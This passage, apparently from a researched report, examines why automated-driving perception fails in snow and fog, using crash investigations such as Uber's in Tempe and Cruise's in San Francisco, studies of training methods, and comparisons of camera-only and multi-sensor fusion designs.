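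At 2.6 seconds, the SUV was travelling at 20 metres per second with 50 metres to go, as in the worked example above. On packed snow, it would still have hit at 45 km/h even if the prediction at that moment had been correct.

According to Keith Laing of *The Detroit News*, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone, on which she had been streaming a television show. The NTSB also criticised Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for cutting the crew from two people to one, and Arizona for having no safety-focused approval process. METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019) adds that the NTSB counted the pedestrian's impairment and her crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors.

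### San Francisco, 2023: a misread collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

The woman was crossing against the signal. She walked across the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human-driven Nissan hit her there at about 35 km/h. She landed in the taxi's lane, 6.5 metres in front of the taxi, which reached her 0.78 seconds later. The taxi began to brake only 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 30 km/h.

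The woman landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have missed her only if it had requested braking by then, and judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, replies that the taxi had enough time if it had reacted immediately, but that alone would require a reaction time of zero. Koopman's point about anticipation is more convincing. The taxi had data on the Nissan hitting her 2.9 seconds before its own impact, but its planning software did not consider collisions between other road users. It held its speed and then sped up slightly. A cautious driver who saw the first collision might have started braking at that point.

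What happened next was more clearly avoidable. After a collision, Cruise's software determined which side of the car had been hit and selected a response. The woman was so close to the front bumper that the car's own body hid all of her except a raised leg from the relevant lidars. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. The car would have stayed where it was after a frontal impact with a person, but because of this error it pulled over. Pulling over is a common minimal risk manoeuvre, which an automated vehicle performs to reach a safe state when it cannot continue. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map.

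The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second and then moved off, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. It then stopped because her body was resisting its motion and one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 30 metres. Her legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them as belonging to a person. The remote assistance staff connected within five seconds, by which time the taxi was pulling over.

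Exponent found no contributing hardware or software fault, so this too was a functional insufficiency. It thought an attentive human would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. Koopman argues that after a collision in which a pedestrian has disappeared from tracking, the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving again. This safeguard would also help in snow, since it doesn't require the sensors to locate the person.

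Police found the Nissan's driver, who had fled, most at fault. Quinn Emanuel blamed Cruise's leadership for failing to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, and the company recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise also paid a $1.5 million penalty for not fully reporting the crash (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Cruise had ceased operating by the time NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2025 (NHTSA, 2025, *Automated Driving System*).

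### Braking for nothing

A false detection can also injure people, usually those in the vehicle behind. If a truck brakes to a stop for no reason, a driver following at 20 metres per second who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 30 metres before braking. To avoid a crash, that driver needs a gap of at least 30 metres if both vehicles brake equally hard, and a longer one if the following vehicle has less grip.

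In the sources cited here, the largest group of reports on this problem concerns trucks with automatic emergency braking, a driver assistance feature. NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2023 after 18 complaints that Daimler's Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle ahead. Trucking Dive reported that some drivers said this happened near bridges and overhead signs.

In October 2025, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports, 24 of them involving a crash and 13 an alleged injury. It lists one report as involving a fatality but also puts the number of deaths at zero. Three versions of Daimler's Detroit Assurance system had similar failure rates, while trucks of the same models with Wabco's OnGuard system instead had significantly fewer claims. This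 suggests that such errors depend at least partly on how the braking system is designed.

Daimler says the vast majority of the false activations are very short and slow the truck by only about 5 mph. The vehicle behind then closes the gap at about 2.2 metres per second, which a driver following at a normal distance can usually correct. This may explain why most of the reports involve no crash. The risk is greater on a slippery road, where the truck may skid or the vehicle behind may have too little grip to slow down in time.

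The reports remain allegations, and NHTSA has not attributed them to snow or any other weather. In April 2026 it was still gathering evidence. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Daimler for its requirements on false positives, the effects of radar interference and misaligned sensors, and how a driver can override the braking. Weather can cause the same kind of error, as when one of Neumeister and Pape's test cars braked hard for artificial rain.

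### Why the supervising driver is often too late

Driver assistance relies on a person to step in when the software fails. Exponent's review of the research, included in Cruise's filing, gives average response times of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds for attentive drivers facing a hazard they expect, and about 2 to 3 seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 22 to 32 metres before the driver responds to the expected hazard, and 40 to 60 metres before the driver responds to the unexpected one. If a pedestrian comes into view 50 metres away on a snowy night, a driver at that speed who needs 2.5 seconds to respond will reach her before starting to brake.

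These are response times for people who were already driving. A supervisor who has looked away must first look back at the road, work out what is happening and realise that the car is not dealing with it. The operator in Tempe looked up about one second before the crash and braked 0.7 seconds after it, so she took about 1.7 seconds from looking up to braking. This is one measured case, not an average, but a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 34 metres in that time.

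A missed detection usually produces no warning, so even an attentive supervisor may not notice it until the car fails to slow down when it should. Suppose a car normally brakes gently at 2 m/s², which takes 100 metres to stop it from 72 km/h. If it hasn't started braking 100 metres from a pedestrian, a supervisor on a dry road has another 73 metres, or 3.6 seconds, before even full braking would be too late. On packed snow, full braking takes 82 metres, which leaves 18 metres, or 0.9 seconds. That is less than drivers' average response time to a hazard they expect. A supervisor can avoid this delay by braking for every pedestrian without waiting to see what the car does, but only if the snow doesn't also hide the pedestrian from the supervisor.

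In its Williston report, the NTSB drew on psychological research to conclude that people are poor at monitoring automation and at tasks that require passive vigilance. Tesla's Autopilot at the time checked only for force on the steering wheel, which shows little about where a driver is looking. Above 45 mph, it could wait between one and five minutes before its first reminder. The driver in Williston received seven visual reminders during the trip, and six of them progressed to a chime. Each time, he met the system's requirements by touching the wheel soon enough to prevent the next stage of warning.

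Those reminders were about his hands. The car couldn't warn him about a truck it had not detected. In Tempe the software did predict the collision, but Uber had designed it not to give an alert during the one-second hold on braking. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

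## The case for better training

Some developers think weather failures come mainly from gaps in training. On this view, the pedestrian's score of 0.41 in snowfall is the result of such a gap, which developers can close with more data, harder examples and larger models.

Better training could help because bad weather usually weakens the signal without destroying it. In the fog example, the camera still recorded some contrast between the pedestrian's coat and the wall behind her. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested had been trained only in clear weather, so they had little exposure to such faint outlines. A detector trained on faint outlines might find her.

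Wayve comes closest to holding this view. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, that systems trained end to end on data are beating "anything we can hand code". Waymo also relies on lidar and radar, but it too trains its AI to handle snow. Waymo's *creating an all weather driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow, from which the company's AI learns "generalizable" solutions that should work in both foggy San Francisco and snowy Denver. Examples are scarce, however. Snow often makes up less than 5% of Waymo's driving data, and rarer conditions a fraction of a percent, according to *Is Waymo ready for winter?*

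### Practising on damaged images

The cheapest remedy is augmentation, which means training on altered copies of images while keeping the original labels. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, proposed a well-known method that works as follows:

1. The program makes three copies of an image and puts each through its own chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating it, shifting it or reducing its number of colours.
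2. It averages the three results, using random weights that add up to 1.
3. It blends this average with the original image, using another random weight.
4. It repeats the first three steps to produce a second altered image.
5. It trains the network to label the original correctly and to give all three versions similar predictions.

Suppose the weights in step 2 are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the original gets a weight of 0.4 in step 3. The final image is then 40% original, with 30%, 18% and 12% from the three chains. The blending matters because a long chain of operations can distort an image beyond recognition.

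Step 5 uses the loss

L(p_orig, y) + λ JS(p_orig; p_1; p_2)

The first term penalises a wrong label on the original image. The second, weighted by λ, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions lie from their average. It is zero when all three agree, and about 0.05 if the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both altered copies. The network therefore learns to ignore changes that don't affect what the image shows.

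Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with artificial corruptions such as snow and frost, and excluded from training any operation that resembled those corruptions. The error score fell by about an eighth for snow, from 86 to 75, and by a ninth for frost, from 81 to 72, on a scale where 100 is the error of an older network, AlexNet. The error on clean images also fell slightly, from 23.9% to 22.4%. But the task was to name the main object in a photograph, which is easier than finding a small pedestrian in a street.

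### Adding snow to the data

Developers can add artificial snow to training data with a simple program that draws random flakes over clear photographs and lowers their contrast. The photographs' labels stay valid because the objects in them haven't moved. But the program doesn't show snow covering lane markings, settling on pedestrians' coats or swirling up behind the car in front.

Generative models can in principle produce all of that. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that Wayve built one, called GAIA, to make video of events too rare or dangerous to record, such as near-collisions. Waymo's version can produce scenes like snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). Developers use these generated worlds for testing as well as training. According to Sequoia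 Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's generated worlds "recombine and magnify" real data rather than replace it. A generator trained on little real snow may produce snow that looks convincing but fades a dark coat by the wrong amount, and a detector trained on those images would learn the same error.

Real snowy images avoid that problem, but people have to label them. Domain adaptation removes the need for those labels by training on labelled clear images and unlabelled snowy ones. In the adversarial version, one network turns each image into internal features, and a second predicts from those features whether the image was clear or snowy. The first network trains to make the second one fail, while a detector that uses the same features trains on the labelled clear images. If this works, a pedestrian in snow produces much the same features as a pedestrian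 in sunshine, and the detector recognises both.

The method can also match the wrong things. If the snowy streets contain fewer people than the clear ones, the first network can fool the second by making snowbanks resemble pedestrians. *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition* (2026) adds weather-specific structure to keep the classes separate. It reports better recognition of fog and blowing sand without losing accuracy on clear scenes, but its task is weather recognition rather than pedestrian detection.

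### Adapting on the road

Domain adaptation requires examples of the new conditions in advance. Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the network while it is in use, without labels. The usual approach is to minimise the entropy of the network's predictions. For a detection with confidence score q, the entropy is

H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q)

It is highest at q = 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1, so minimising it pushes q towards 0 or 1. The idea is that snow moves scores towards the middle, and the adjustment should reverse this.

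Minimising entropy pushes one pedestrian's score of 0.62 towards 1 but another's score of 0.41 towards 0. Because all detections share the parameters being adjusted, the second pedestrian's score may still rise if most others do, but the formula does not favour the correct answer. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, warn that entropy alone can make a model confidently wrong.

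The method therefore adds a second signal, the error between where the model predicted a moment ago that its own car would be and where the car actually is. It keeps an adjustment only if this error shrinks. The method changes about 0.01% of the model's parameters by the paper's own counts (0.11% according to the abstract) and takes about 20 milliseconds per frame.

With heavy artificial snow, the method undid only 26% of the increase in path error and 20% of the increase in collisions, averaged over six driving models. For one of them, UniAD, snow raised the collision rate from 0.29% to 0.97%, and adaptation lowered it to 0.84%. The second signal seems to matter, because in a separate test with image noise, entropy alone undid 4.5% of the increase in collisions, while the full method undid 35%.

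Most of these tests used recordings, in which the model had no control over the car. A car that follows the model's plan will tend to end up where the model predicted, even if the plan was bad, so the second signal may be less informative in real driving. However, Fang and colleagues report a simulated drive in which the adapted model avoided a sideswipe that the original model did not.

### Larger models, and ten families under one protocol

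Large vision-language models learn from huge collections of images and text, including winter scenes, before they are trained to drive. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *RoboDriveVLM* that driving systems built on such models withstood most simulated sensor corruptions better than other systems, but still not well enough. They also argue that minimising entropy is poorly suited to these models, because their confidence is already high and depends on the length of the output.

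Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*, provide the most thorough test of training methods for these models. They ran ten families of vision-language-action models under one protocol, along with a driving model that uses no language model. Their main test set has 12,146 recorded scenes. In each scene, the model plans four seconds of driving, and a simulator scores the plan from 0 to 100:

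score = 100 × NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, and DAC whether it stays on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so failing either one can reduce it to zero. The rest is a weighted average of progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C). A safe, comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores about 92. Small differences in the average score across scenes can therefore matter. A loss of 2.2 points could mean that one scene in 40 fell from 90 to zero. A model can also score well above zero without useful camera images. One still scored 53 when the researchers replaced every image with plain grey, because it also receives the car's own motion and a navigation command.

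To test augmentation, Fu and colleagues trained a planner to imitate human driving on equal shares of clean, blurred and darkened images. This cut its average loss under blur and darkness from 2.20 points to 0.38, without worsening its performance on clean images. They then tested the planner on three corruptions it had not trained on. In the training run for which they reported each corruption separately, the average loss fell by 0.61 points, almost entirely because the planner did better under motion blur, which is similar to the blur it had trained on. It barely improved under image noise or heavy compression.

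Model size had a less consistent effect. After reinforcement learning, a planner built on a language model with 8 billion parameters lost 1.89 fewer points under blur than one with 2 billion, about the same benefit as augmentation. Fu and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because the two planners also differed in their initial imitation training. The larger model had no advantage in snow, where the 2-billion-parameter version of ReCogDrive lost 5.77 points and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 5.82.

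In reinforcement learning here, the model generates eight plans for a scene, the simulator scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In three comparisons with the smaller ReCogDrive, this raised the score on clean images by more than four points. Its effect on robustness varied. The loss under blur and darkness shrank by 1.04 points for the Qwen-Drive model and grew by 0.60 for NoRD. When Fu and colleagues applied it to their augmented planner, the loss rose from 0.38 to 0.84. Under blur, the planner made more progress but kept smaller safety margins and caused more collisions.

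Fu and colleagues trained their planners without snow and added artificial snow to the test images. The table gives scores after reinforcement learning, except for OneVL, which was trained without it.

| Model | Clean images | Snow | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 88.72 | 1.78 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 86.13 | 2.80 |
| DriveBase+ | 91.27 | 86.02 | 5.25 |
| DriveBase | 91.05 | 86.02 | 5.03 |
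| ReCogDrive, 8 billion | 90.91 | 85.09 | 5.82 |
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion | 90.71 | 84.94 | 5.77 |
| NoRD | 85.80 | 79.99 | 5.81 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 78.28 | 12.07 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 56.87 | 32.61 |

Snow changed the models' ranking more than any other corruption did. Of the 55 possible pairs among 11 models, 17 swapped order. AutoVLA fell from sixth to last, with a score not far above what a model can get from grey images, while OneVL rose from seventh to second. Qwen-Drive's score fell only slightly, which suggests that some training recipes can prepare a model for snow, but the study doesn't isolate the cause. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since Qwen-Drive is smaller than the larger ReCogDrive.

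Fu and colleagues built two models from these findings, DriveBase and DriveBase+. DriveBase is the augmented planner with 2 billion parameters after reinforcement learning. DriveBase+ uses the larger language model, and they trained both that model and the planner on the damaged images before any reinforcement learning. It had the best score of the models they compared on clean images and under each of the five main corruptions. Under those five, it lost an average of 0.48 points, about half of DriveBase's 0.98.

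Adjusting the language model helped only when combined with augmentation. Under severe blur and darkness, adjusting it on damaged images cut the loss by 0.66 points, while adjusting it on clean images increased the loss by 0.33 points. In snow, DriveBase+ scored the same as DriveBase.

Supporters of better training would naturally suggest training on snow, which this study did not try. One further experiment supports their view. When Fu and colleagues added motion blur, compression and noise to the training of DriveBase+, its average loss in fog, rain, snow and overexposure fell by another 0.31 points, although it had still trained on none of these conditions. Training on more varied image damage therefore helped, but the gain was small compared with the 5 points lost in snow.

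### Restoring what the weather removed

Another approach cleans up the detector's input instead of changing the detector. A restoration network trains on pairs of images, one clear and one with added snow, and learns to turn the snowy image into the clear one. The detector then runs on the cleaned image. The network may remove a faint pedestrian along with the flakes, because it is trained to produce clear images, not correct detections.

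*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies restoration at a later stage instead. Many driving systems merge their camera images into internal features laid out as a map of the street from above. Zhuo and colleagues tried restoration at three stages under image noise and scored how well the resulting map of vehicles overlapped the true one, with 100 as a perfect match. Restoring the top-down features scored 31.6, compared with 18.7 for restoring the final output and 16.4 for restoring the features of the individual camera images.

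Their system, RESBev, works in two steps. It first predicts the current top-down features from the previous ones and the car's own movement. It then uses this prediction to pick out matching information from the current, damaged features:

f_rec = f_pred + α · CrossAttn(f_pred, f_corrupt)

Here f_pred is the prediction, f_corrupt the damaged features and f_rec the restored result. CrossAttn searches the damaged features for information consistent with the prediction. The value of α is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to set it lower when the current images are worse.

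Zhuo and colleagues trained RESBev on fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two kinds of adversarial attack (small pixel changes designed to fool a network). They tested it on five other problems: snow, darkness, noise, failed cameras and a third kind of attack. In artificial snow, RESBev raised the map score of a widely used model, BEVFormer, from 28.1 to 38.9, compared with 46.7 in clear conditions. Snow also cut BEVFormer's score for detecting objects in 3D from 51.8 to 30.2. RESBev raised that score to 50.9. BEVDiffuser, which uses a diffusion model to remove noise from the features, raised it to 43.7. RESBev slowed the system only from 2.7 to 2.4 frames per second, but both speeds are far too low for driving.

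This is the best evidence here that training on some kinds of damage can help with others. But RESBev seems to rely heavily on memory. With RESBev, another model, SimpleBEV, scored 33.7 in light snow and 33.8 in heavy snow. Without it, SimpleBEV's score fell from 22.9 to 12.6. If the amount of snow makes no difference, the current images can't be contributing much. They also added little in a test on the trained corruptions, where SimpleBEV scored 30.1 with the prediction alone and 32.8 with the current images added.

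In another test, a third model's score fell by only 2% over 50 consecutive snowy frames. Memory alone should go out of date over that many frames, so this result is hard to reconcile with the others and needs replication.

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction cannot account for sudden events, such as a car entering the scene. It would also miss a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. Only the snowy images could reveal her, and RESBev searches those for information that agrees with the prediction. The map scores count only vehicles, so they don't measure how often RESBev would discard evidence of a pedestrian like her.

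### What training cannot supply

Critics object that training covers only the kinds of damage someone thought of. Hendrycks and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks memorised the corruptions they had trained on, and in which training on some types of blur did not help with others. Fu and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Supporters can point to AugMix and RESBev, which both improved performance in snow without training on it. In both cases, though, the researchers added the snow to ordinary images by computer, whereas a real storm also covers the road, the people and the lens.

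A more basic objection concerns information that never reached the sensor. If X is the street, Y the camera image and Z anything that software computes from that image alone, information theory gives

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Processing can make the information in an image easier to use, but it cannot add to it. Suppose frost hides the part of the image where the pedestrian would be. The street with her and the street without her then produce the same image, so any software must give the same answer for both. Training can teach the system that people often stand in such places, which is a good reason to slow down, but it can't tell the system whether someone is there now.

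Supporters reply that a car can use more than one image. A flake that covers a pedestrian in one frame has usually moved by the next, so other frames in the video can show the pedestrian. Zhuo and colleagues tested the use of multiple frames under noise. A single frame scored 15.5, two ways of merging past and present frames scored 20.2 and 22.3, and a prediction from past frames scored 30.1. Larger models might make better use of such context, for example by predicting that a person who has walked behind a van will reappear on the other side.

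This reply works for brief gaps, but a memory of where a pedestrian was soon becomes misleading. Walking at 1.5 metres per second, she covers 3 metres in two seconds, enough to get from the kerb to the middle of the car's path. Extra frames don't guarantee good performance in snow either. AutoVLA uses four frames from each of three cameras and lost more performance in snow than any other model in the table, though it differs from them in many other ways.

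The reply fails for frost on the lens, because the frost spoils every frame until something removes it. CleanTechnica's *New Waymo Driver* (2024) quotes Waymo as saying that it has fitted "preventive measures for each sensor to maintain a clear view", including in freezing temperatures, so the company does not leave this problem to training.

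## Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor

When frost hides a pedestrian from a car's camera, no amount of training will help the software find her in the images, but a radar on the same car may still detect her. Waymo and most other developers of driverless cars therefore combine cameras with lidar and radar. Tesla uses cameras alone and argues that the extra sensors make a car less safe.

### Tesla's case for cameras

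Tesla bases its case for cameras alone on the fact that people drive by sight. TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021) reports that Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's chief AI scientist, argued that people judge depth and speed from what they see and that Tesla's neural network had learned to do the same. According to New India Abroad, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI and software, in January 2026 called self-driving an AI problem, "not a sensor problem," because the cameras already capture enough information.

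Tesla also argues that more sensors mean more conflicts. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, asked in a post that Electrek (2025) quotes, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He said that this ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer.

Older car radar did cause trouble because it did not measure height. A bridge over the road could produce much the same echo as a vehicle stopped ahead. Cadence describes examples from Karpathy's talk in which a bridge abutment and a parked truck caused problems for Tesla's older software, which used radar, but not for the camera-only version. Cadence adds that Karpathy was unlikely to show examples in which the camera-only version did worse.

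The last argument is that cameras are cheaper than lidar, so Tesla can fit them to every car it sells and learn from what they record. By 2021 it had a training set of a million ten-second videos with 6 billion labelled objects. A larger fleet also encounters rare events, such as whiteouts, more often. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* notes that serving the American market alone would take millions of driverless vehicles, so the cost of each one affects how fast a service can grow.

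Karpathy also objected that lidar requires detailed maps, which are hard to keep up to date. The lidar detectors that Yang and Bos tested find cars without a map, so his objection applies to using maps, not to lidar itself.

Tesla's own methods count against the argument about conflicts between sensors. Its engineers used radar data to check the labels on their training videos, and disagreement between camera and radar was one of more than 200 signals that helped them find errors. But the engineers could take their time over each case, while a moving car has to decide immediately.

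Evidence on what happened after Tesla dropped radar is thin. Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* reports Tesla's claim that its camera-only cars were at least as safe as those with radar. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* relays a *Washington Post* report in which former employees, safety officials and others described an increase in crashes and near misses. Tesla has an interest in its own claim, and the *Post* report relies partly on anonymous sources.

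### Waymo's case for several sensors

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls multiple kinds of sensor "indispensable". Lidar measures shapes, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The physics supports combining them, because radar works in the fog and low sun that impair cameras, but it cannot read lane markings.

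John Krafcik, a former chief executive of Waymo, disputes the comparison with human drivers because he thinks human vision is far more capable than the cameras on a Tesla (Electrek, 2026). Human sight is also a poor standard for bad weather, because people have trouble seeing in fog and snow.

### Where to combine the data

Sensor fusion means combining readings from several sensors into one picture, and software can do this at three stages.

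An early-fusion system combines the raw data from its sensors. It might project lidar points onto the camera image, so that some pixels have a distance as well as a colour, and pass the result to a single network.

In mid-level fusion, each sensor has its own network, and the software merges the internal features these networks produce. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example, BEVFusion. It estimates how far away the object at each camera pixel is and uses these estimates to place the camera features on a top-down map of the street. It then adds the lidar features to the same map, and another network finds objects in the combined map.

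In late fusion, each sensor has its own complete detector, and the software combines their detections. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) explains that this method discards faint clues that a joint network could have used. But it adds that in early and mid-level fusion, damage to one sensor's data can spoil the features that the whole system depends on, and engineers may have to retrain all of it.

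Late fusion can use Bayes' rule to combine the scores:

odds of a person = prior odds × L_camera × L_lidar

Each L is a likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more often the detector gives that score when a person is there than when nobody is. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 50. The camera gives the pedestrian in the snow a score of 0.41, for which L is 4, and the lidar gives her a score for which L is 25. The probability that she is there is 7% based on the camera alone and 33% based on the lidar alone. Together they give odds of 100 to 50, or a probability of 67%. A reasonable answer to Musk's question about which sensor wins is that neither has to, because the software can weigh the evidence from both.

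### How a blinded camera keeps its influence

The calculation is only as accurate as its likelihood ratios, which engineers often estimate from clear-weather data. Suppose the camera detector misses 5% of nearby pedestrians in clear air. If it reports nothing, the likelihood ratio is about 0.05, which is strong evidence that nobody is there.

When frost covers the lens, the camera detects nothing whether or not anyone is there, so the correct ratio is 1. If the lidar's evidence has a ratio of 100, the correct odds are 100 to 50, or a probability of 67%. Software that still uses the clear-weather ratio multiplies these odds by 0.05 and gets a probability of 9%, because it counts the blocked camera's output as evidence that no one is there.

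A network that merges features can make the same mistake, and engineers will find it harder to spot. If the camera was informative in every training example, training does not discourage the network from relying heavily on it. A frosted image still produces feature values, and the network processes them as if they described the street.

The harm from a degraded sensor depends on how much the network relies on it. Kumar and colleagues tested BEVFusion without retraining it. They blurred parts of the camera images, using patterns from dirty lenses, and in a separate test deleted lidar points at random. Mean average precision fell from 68.5 with both sensors intact to 65.7 with blurred images and 50.1 with missing lidar points, so this model relied mainly on lidar.

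Even damaged data helped in this test. With blurred images, the combined system scored slightly above the 64.7 for lidar alone, and with missing lidar points it scored well above the 35.6 for clean camera images alone. But deleting points at random is less damaging than fog, which especially removes distant points and adds false ones nearby. The score also depends on accurate positions, which favours lidar over cameras that recognise a car but misjudge its distance.

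### Weighting sensors by how informative they are

Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, proposed an early method for reducing a sensor's influence when its data become uninformative. Their test car had a camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera, which sends out infrared flashes and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance is due back. This excludes most of the light that nearby fog reflects. The method works as follows:

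1. The software converts each sensor's readings into an image from the camera's viewpoint.
2. It calculates the entropy of each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of pixels with brightness i.
3. The network turns these entropies into multipliers between 0 and 1 and applies them to the features from each sensor.
4. During training, the program drops sensors at random and sets their entropy to zero, so the network learns to manage without them.

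A patch of uniform white fog has an entropy of 0. A patch that is half dark coat and half pale wall has an entropy of 1, and one whose 256 pixels all differ has the maximum of 8. But entropy measures variety rather than usefulness, so snowflakes scattered across a patch would also raise it.

Bijelic and colleagues trained the network only on clear-weather data and tested it on recordings from 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe. The table gives the average precision for cars that are moderately difficult to detect.

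| Method | Clear | Dense fog | Snow or rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 75.8 | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Lidar alone | 57.3 | 25.2 | 52.3 |
| All sensors, raw data combined | 76.6 | 69.2 | 73.7 |
| All sensors, features combined near the end | 78.0 | 68.5 | 75.3 |
| All sensors, features exchanged throughout | 80.3 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| The same, with entropy weighting | 85.6 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

In dense fog, the two simplest kinds of fusion scored 9 to 10 points below the camera alone. The fog had blinded the lidar, which the networks had learned to rely on in clear air. This is the danger Musk describes. But the network with entropy weighting beat the camera by 3 points in dense fog and by 9 in snow or rain, so the danger comes from how the software combines the sensors. The weighting also added 5 points in clear weather, which suggests its benefit isn't specific to fog.

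### Recent results in snow and fog

Newer high-resolution radar, often called 4D radar, also measures height, which helps distinguish a bridge from a truck. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added a camera to two detectors, L4DR and 3D-LRF, that already combined this kind of radar with lidar. They tested the detectors on K-Radar, where snow, rain or fog completely blocks the camera's view in some recordings. The scores are average precision for sedans, seen from above.

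| Test | Detector | Lidar and radar | Camera added | Camera added, with reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view fully hidden | L4DR | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| Camera view fully hidden | 3D-LRF | 38.8 | 25.4 | 38.4 |
| Heavy snow | L4DR | 53.8 | 53.2 | 60.4 |
| Heavy snow | 3D-LRF | 36.0 | 40.9 | 49.6 |

3D-LRF's score fell by about a third when its camera was blinded. The training data included bad weather, but that alone did not teach the networks to ignore a useless image.

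Park and colleagues' method estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each part of the image and multiplies the camera features there by 0.2 + 0.8R, so even an unusable region keeps a fifth of its strength. They labelled recordings by how much of the camera's view was hidden, then trained the network so that camera features agreed with the lidar and radar features when the view was clear but not when it was hidden. The full method raised L4DR's overall score from 78.6 to 82.0, while the weighting without this training lowered it to 76.4.

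The weighting accounts for only part of the gains in heavy snow. Park and colleagues also kept the original lidar and radar network fixed while they trained the camera part, and this alone brought the two detectors' scores to 58.4 and 48.6. When detections also had to have the right height, L4DR's score in heavy snow rose only from 37.0 to 37.8. The weighted L4DR processed only about four frames per second.

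Adding lidar helped in heavy snow even when a detector already had radar. A detector called CRN scored 40.4 with camera and radar, and 49.1 after Park and colleagues added lidar.

Venkatachalam and colleagues adapted late fusion to fog by correcting the sensors' likelihood ratios. A small network processes the camera image around each possible pedestrian and moves a sensor's ratio towards 1 when conditions make that sensor unreliable. In artificial fog with visibilities of 30 to 75 metres, average precision stayed at about 56%, a relative improvement of 14% over late fusion with fixed ratios. But the network's only input is the camera image, which might show that the lens is frosted but not how well the lidar is working.

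*SARFusion* (2026) goes further by selecting camera, lidar or both for each object. Such methods may do worse in weather that was not in their training data. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) warns that many tests of lidar and radar fusion use the same types of weather for training and testing.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose two sensors each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss her once in a million encounters (1,000 × 1,000).

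Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both. With p as the failure rate of each sensor and β as the shared fraction, the rate at which both fail is

P(both) ≈ β p + ((1 − β) p)²

This gives 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times worse than if the sensors failed independently. The 5% value for β is only an illustration, but the shared term dominates even at 1%. A third sensor would reduce the independent figure to one in a billion, but the overall figure would still be about 1 in 20,000 if the shared cause disables all three.

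Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event, such as a snowstorm, disables several safeguards at once. In Aksoy's drive, for example, wet snow impaired the lidar and camera quickly and the radar more slowly. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) includes such failures in its tests, where simulated fog, rain, snow and glare all damage camera and lidar data together.

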